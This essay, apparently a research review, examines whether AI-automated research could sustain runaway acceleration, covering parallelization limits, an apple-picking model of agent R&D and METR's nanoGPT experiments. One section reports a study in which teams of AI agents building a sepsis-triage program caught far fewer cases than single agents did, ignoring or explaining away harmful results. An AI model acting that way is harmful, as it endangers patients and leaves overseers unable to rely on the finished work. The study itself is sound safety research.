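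Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how much each improvement in AI raises research effort. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many benchmarks. By their rough calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index raised research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold increase in productivity after AI models gained 16 points, or about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the increase. They conclude that this feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but appeared to be getting stronger.

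They also expect growth spurts, because AI will be better at improving some parts of training than others. Suppose two processes each use half the computing in a training run, and agents can improve only one. Even if they reduce the computing it needs to almost nothing, the whole run becomes only twice as efficient. Progress looks like the start of an acceleration until the process that agents cannot improve accounts for nearly all the computing that remains.

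### Phil Trammell's limit on parallel research

These forecasts assume that a growing number of AI researchers can all work usefully at the same time. The economist Phil Trammell examines that assumption in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A factory with twice as many workers and machines can make at least twice as many robots by duplicating its work. But Trammell points out that two research teams that discover the same algorithm have produced hardly more than one team would. Doubling the number of researchers helps only if they can do different useful work and combine the results.

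Standard growth models allow for some duplication of effort. For example, doubling the number of researchers may raise the rate of progress by only 50%. But in these models, every further doubling raises it by the same proportion, so a large enough research force could achieve any amount of progress in ten minutes. Trammell considers this implausible. A crowd of today's engineers could not double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install and test them, and use what they learn to find more.

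Trammell adds parallelization technology to the standard model, meaning whatever allows research to be divided, carried out simultaneously, coordinated and recombined. Examples include simulators that let many teams test ideas at once and software for managing teams of agents. Either the research inputs or the technology for using them in parallel limits effective research, whichever is scarcer.

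Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 agents and could coordinate 10,000. If the number of agents grows tenfold each year and the number it can coordinate doubles, after two years it will have 100,000 agents but be able to coordinate only 40,000. After three years, it will be able to coordinate 80,000 of its million agents. Because more chips would help very little at that point, the laboratory could gain much more from a better way of dividing the work.

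What happens after AI fully automates research depends on how fast this technology improves. Suppose that without any limit on parallel work, progress would accelerate indefinitely. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research inputs grow, the limit makes no difference and progress accelerates as in the standard model.
- If it improves faster than technology in general but more slowly than research inputs grow, progress still accelerates indefinitely, but less quickly.
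- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but that rate does not keep rising.

So an r above 1 is still necessary for an explosion on fixed inputs, but no longer sufficient. Trammell believes a shortage of researchers has usually limited technological progress more than difficulty coordinating them has. If he is right, we can learn little from historical data about a limit that matters only once there are millions of AI researchers.

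Trammell identifies two bottlenecks in AI research. One is that experiments have to run partly in sequence, because each training step uses the result of the last, and researchers often need one result to choose the next experiment. More chips allow more experiments at once, but do not shorten these sequences. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) had already noted that investment generally speeds up a research programme less when its problems must be solved in order.

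A laboratory can sometimes replace a sequence of experiments with a larger number run in parallel. Suppose it has to make five design choices with four options each, and every test takes a week. If it settles one choice at a time, testing all four options in the same week and keeping the best, it needs 20 tests over five weeks. If it tests every combination at once, it needs only one week but 4⁵, or 1,024, tests. With ten choices, it would need more than a million tests. In an extreme example from Trammell, a model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, which is too many to store, let alone test.

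The other bottleneck is coordination. A million researchers are useful only if they can spread themselves across promising directions, learn from one another's results and integrate their work. A laboratory can get better at organising them, but learning how is a research problem with the same limits.

Trammell thinks AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same parameters and background information, and they can share code and experiment records immediately, without years of education. Replacing human researchers with AI could therefore produce a large one-time jump in how many can work together, but there would still be a limit.

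Being identical is also a disadvantage, because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. The agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study converged on a few approaches unless each received a different starting direction. But Trammell expects future training to make teams of agents more varied than human teams. AI could also speed up research without more parallel work, for instance if each agent develops better research taste.

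To measure the limit, Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training nanoGPT faster, for a fixed period. Researchers would look for the point where additional agents mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way. They would then improve the coordination tools and see how far that point moves. A larger group may also slow down because it has used up the easiest ideas, so the experiment would need careful design.

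The history of the nanoGPT contest could provide further evidence. Separate teams could have found two past improvements at the same time if the improvements work equally well in either order, but not if one works only after the other, however many researchers were added. However, the contest is unusually easy to divide, so adding researchers could stop speeding up a laboratory's own research much sooner.

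### What goes wrong in teams of agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on coordination. In November, the researchers compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model. One agent in each team managed the project and divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

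The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000, sending a patient home cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if no one was treated unnecessarily. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's choice as their standard.

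Teams gave much less weight to safety than a single agent running on the same model did. The share of sepsis cases they caught was about 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 points lower with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 points lower with Opus 4.6, but only 1 to 5 points lower with two less capable models. On another task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference of the five models, so more capable models were not consistently worse in teams.

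Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer concentrated on one module and was less likely to test the whole program. Agents that noticed a harmful result were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's job. Following a narrow assignment can be sensible for one agent, but here no agent made sure the finished program was safe.

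The best remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety, with permission to change any module, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone before dividing the work. A group chat helped some of the more capable models but did not reliably solve the problem, and neither did having agents review one another's modules.

A research team could fail in much the same way. One agent might prepare the training text, another write the update rule and a third run the comparison, while none of them checks whether test data has slipped into the training text. Each agent would have completed its task, but the result would be worthless. Appointing one agent to check the whole experiment would be a simple parallelization technology. The study shows that some of the labour saved by dividing a project has to go into overseeing the whole. But it measured how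 teams weighed safety against cost, not how fast they worked, so it doesn't show how many agents could work on one research problem.

### Easy gains and hard ones

Agents may also stop helping because they have found everything within their ability. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare them to robots that pick apples cheaply but can reach only the lower branches. People are slower, but they can pick from the whole tree. If λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, the share left on the tree is

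λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are how quickly each finds apples for a given amount of money. The first term covers the low apples, which people and agents can both pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose half of the possible improvements to a training script are easy enough for agents to find. For each additional $1,000 spent on them, people find about 10% of all the remaining improvements, while agents find about 40% of the remaining easy ones (r_H = 0.1 and r_A = 0.5 per $1,000). The table shows the share of improvements a laboratory would find.

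| Budget | Agents only | People only | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 32% | 18% | 32% |
| $10,000 | 50% | 63% | 70% |
| $20,000 | 50% | 86% | 89% |

The best plan is to spend about the first $2,770 on agents and the rest on people. This saves about $1,900 compared with using people alone, whether the total budget is $10,000 or $20,000. The agents give the project a head start but don't change the proportional rate at which people make progress afterward. Running the agents again adds almost nothing, so even if one agent accomplishes as much as one person, two agents accomplish less than two people.

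In standard forecasts, a better AI model permanently raises the pace of research. Cunningham and Shetty instead predict a separate jump in progress with each generation of models, as better agents find improvements that earlier ones couldn't. These jumps could still lead to a self-sustaining acceleration if each generation improves the next by more than it was itself improved. Whether that happens depends on how many easy improvements remain for each generation to find. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do better at prompting and other work that can be tested quickly than at pre-training.

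In July, METR (2026) used the nanoGPT contest to estimate the budget at which people become a better investment than agents. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. METR then started six agents from a record set in March, when training took about 86 seconds. It spent more than $10,000 and estimated that people became the better investment at a budget between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model.

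When METR repeated the agents' tests, it found no real improvement from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but significant improvements from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR's setup encouraged the agents to run too many. The Decoder reports that total human effort on the contest came to an estimated $250,000, so the agents' contribution was small by comparison.

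It also notes that METR did not test newer models available at the time, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Several generations have followed. In the later *TasteVal* study, Opus 5.5 reached the best experts' scores with less than half the computing on average, which suggests that the boundary between easy and hard improvements is moving quickly. METR's figures are therefore poor evidence about December's agents, but repeating its method would show whether their progress still stalls.

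The apple-picking model implies that a supplier whose agent runs on the same general model as the laboratory's own agents will mostly find improvements the laboratory has already made. It also implies that a laboratory's spending on agents is a poor guide to their value. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) argues that agents often either do a task cheaply or cannot do it at all, so a laboratory soon runs out of useful ways to spend more on them. If it spends $1 million on agents and $1 million on people, the agents might produce $5 million of value and the people $2 million.

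People keep their value in this model only while there are improvements that agents cannot find. The model leaves out collaboration between people and agents, which may achieve more than either could alone. It also treats every improvement as independent, although a human discovery may make many easy new improvements possible. For example, a new update rule has settings that agents could tune.

### What separability changes in a forecast

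Forecasters often use the length of tasks AI can complete to estimate the share of research it can do. Tadepalli assumes AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. In this model, each time that length doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human work. But a short task may depend on knowledge of the whole project.

Suppose people still do 20% of the work, and a quarter of that consists of tasks too entangled to hand over. If only a task's length determined whether agents could do it, five doublings of the length they can handle would reduce the human share from 20% to about 0.2%. At METR's most recent estimate of 3.6 months per doubling, this would take 18 months. If the entangled tasks remain, the human share falls only to about 5.2%. Amdahl's law then limits the speed-up to about 19 times, compared with about 490 times if only length mattered.

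The entangled share could also shrink as agents and record-keeping improve, so a forecast should estimate both its current size and how fast it is falling. The forecast should also include the human time spent on handover and the number of agents that can work usefully at once. Published success rates for delegated tasks do not include handover time, but laboratories could ask researchers to record it.

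Research would not be guaranteed to speed up even if it could be divided perfectly. A laboratory might divide its research among a million agents without any losses and still slow down, either because the agents improve too slowly to make up for new ideas getting harder to find, or because it has too few chips to test those ideas. Research that nobody can divide could still speed up enormously if a single agent could do all of it much faster than people.

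In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing how fast AI systems are becoming more efficient would remove 45% of the uncertainty about a self-sustaining acceleration, while knowing all five other inputs together would remove 24%. The elasticity between tasks (how easily one can replace another) accounts for only 2% by itself, which suggests it is a minor issue. But none of the six inputs represents handover time or the number of agents that can work in parallel, so the simulations cannot show how much those matter.
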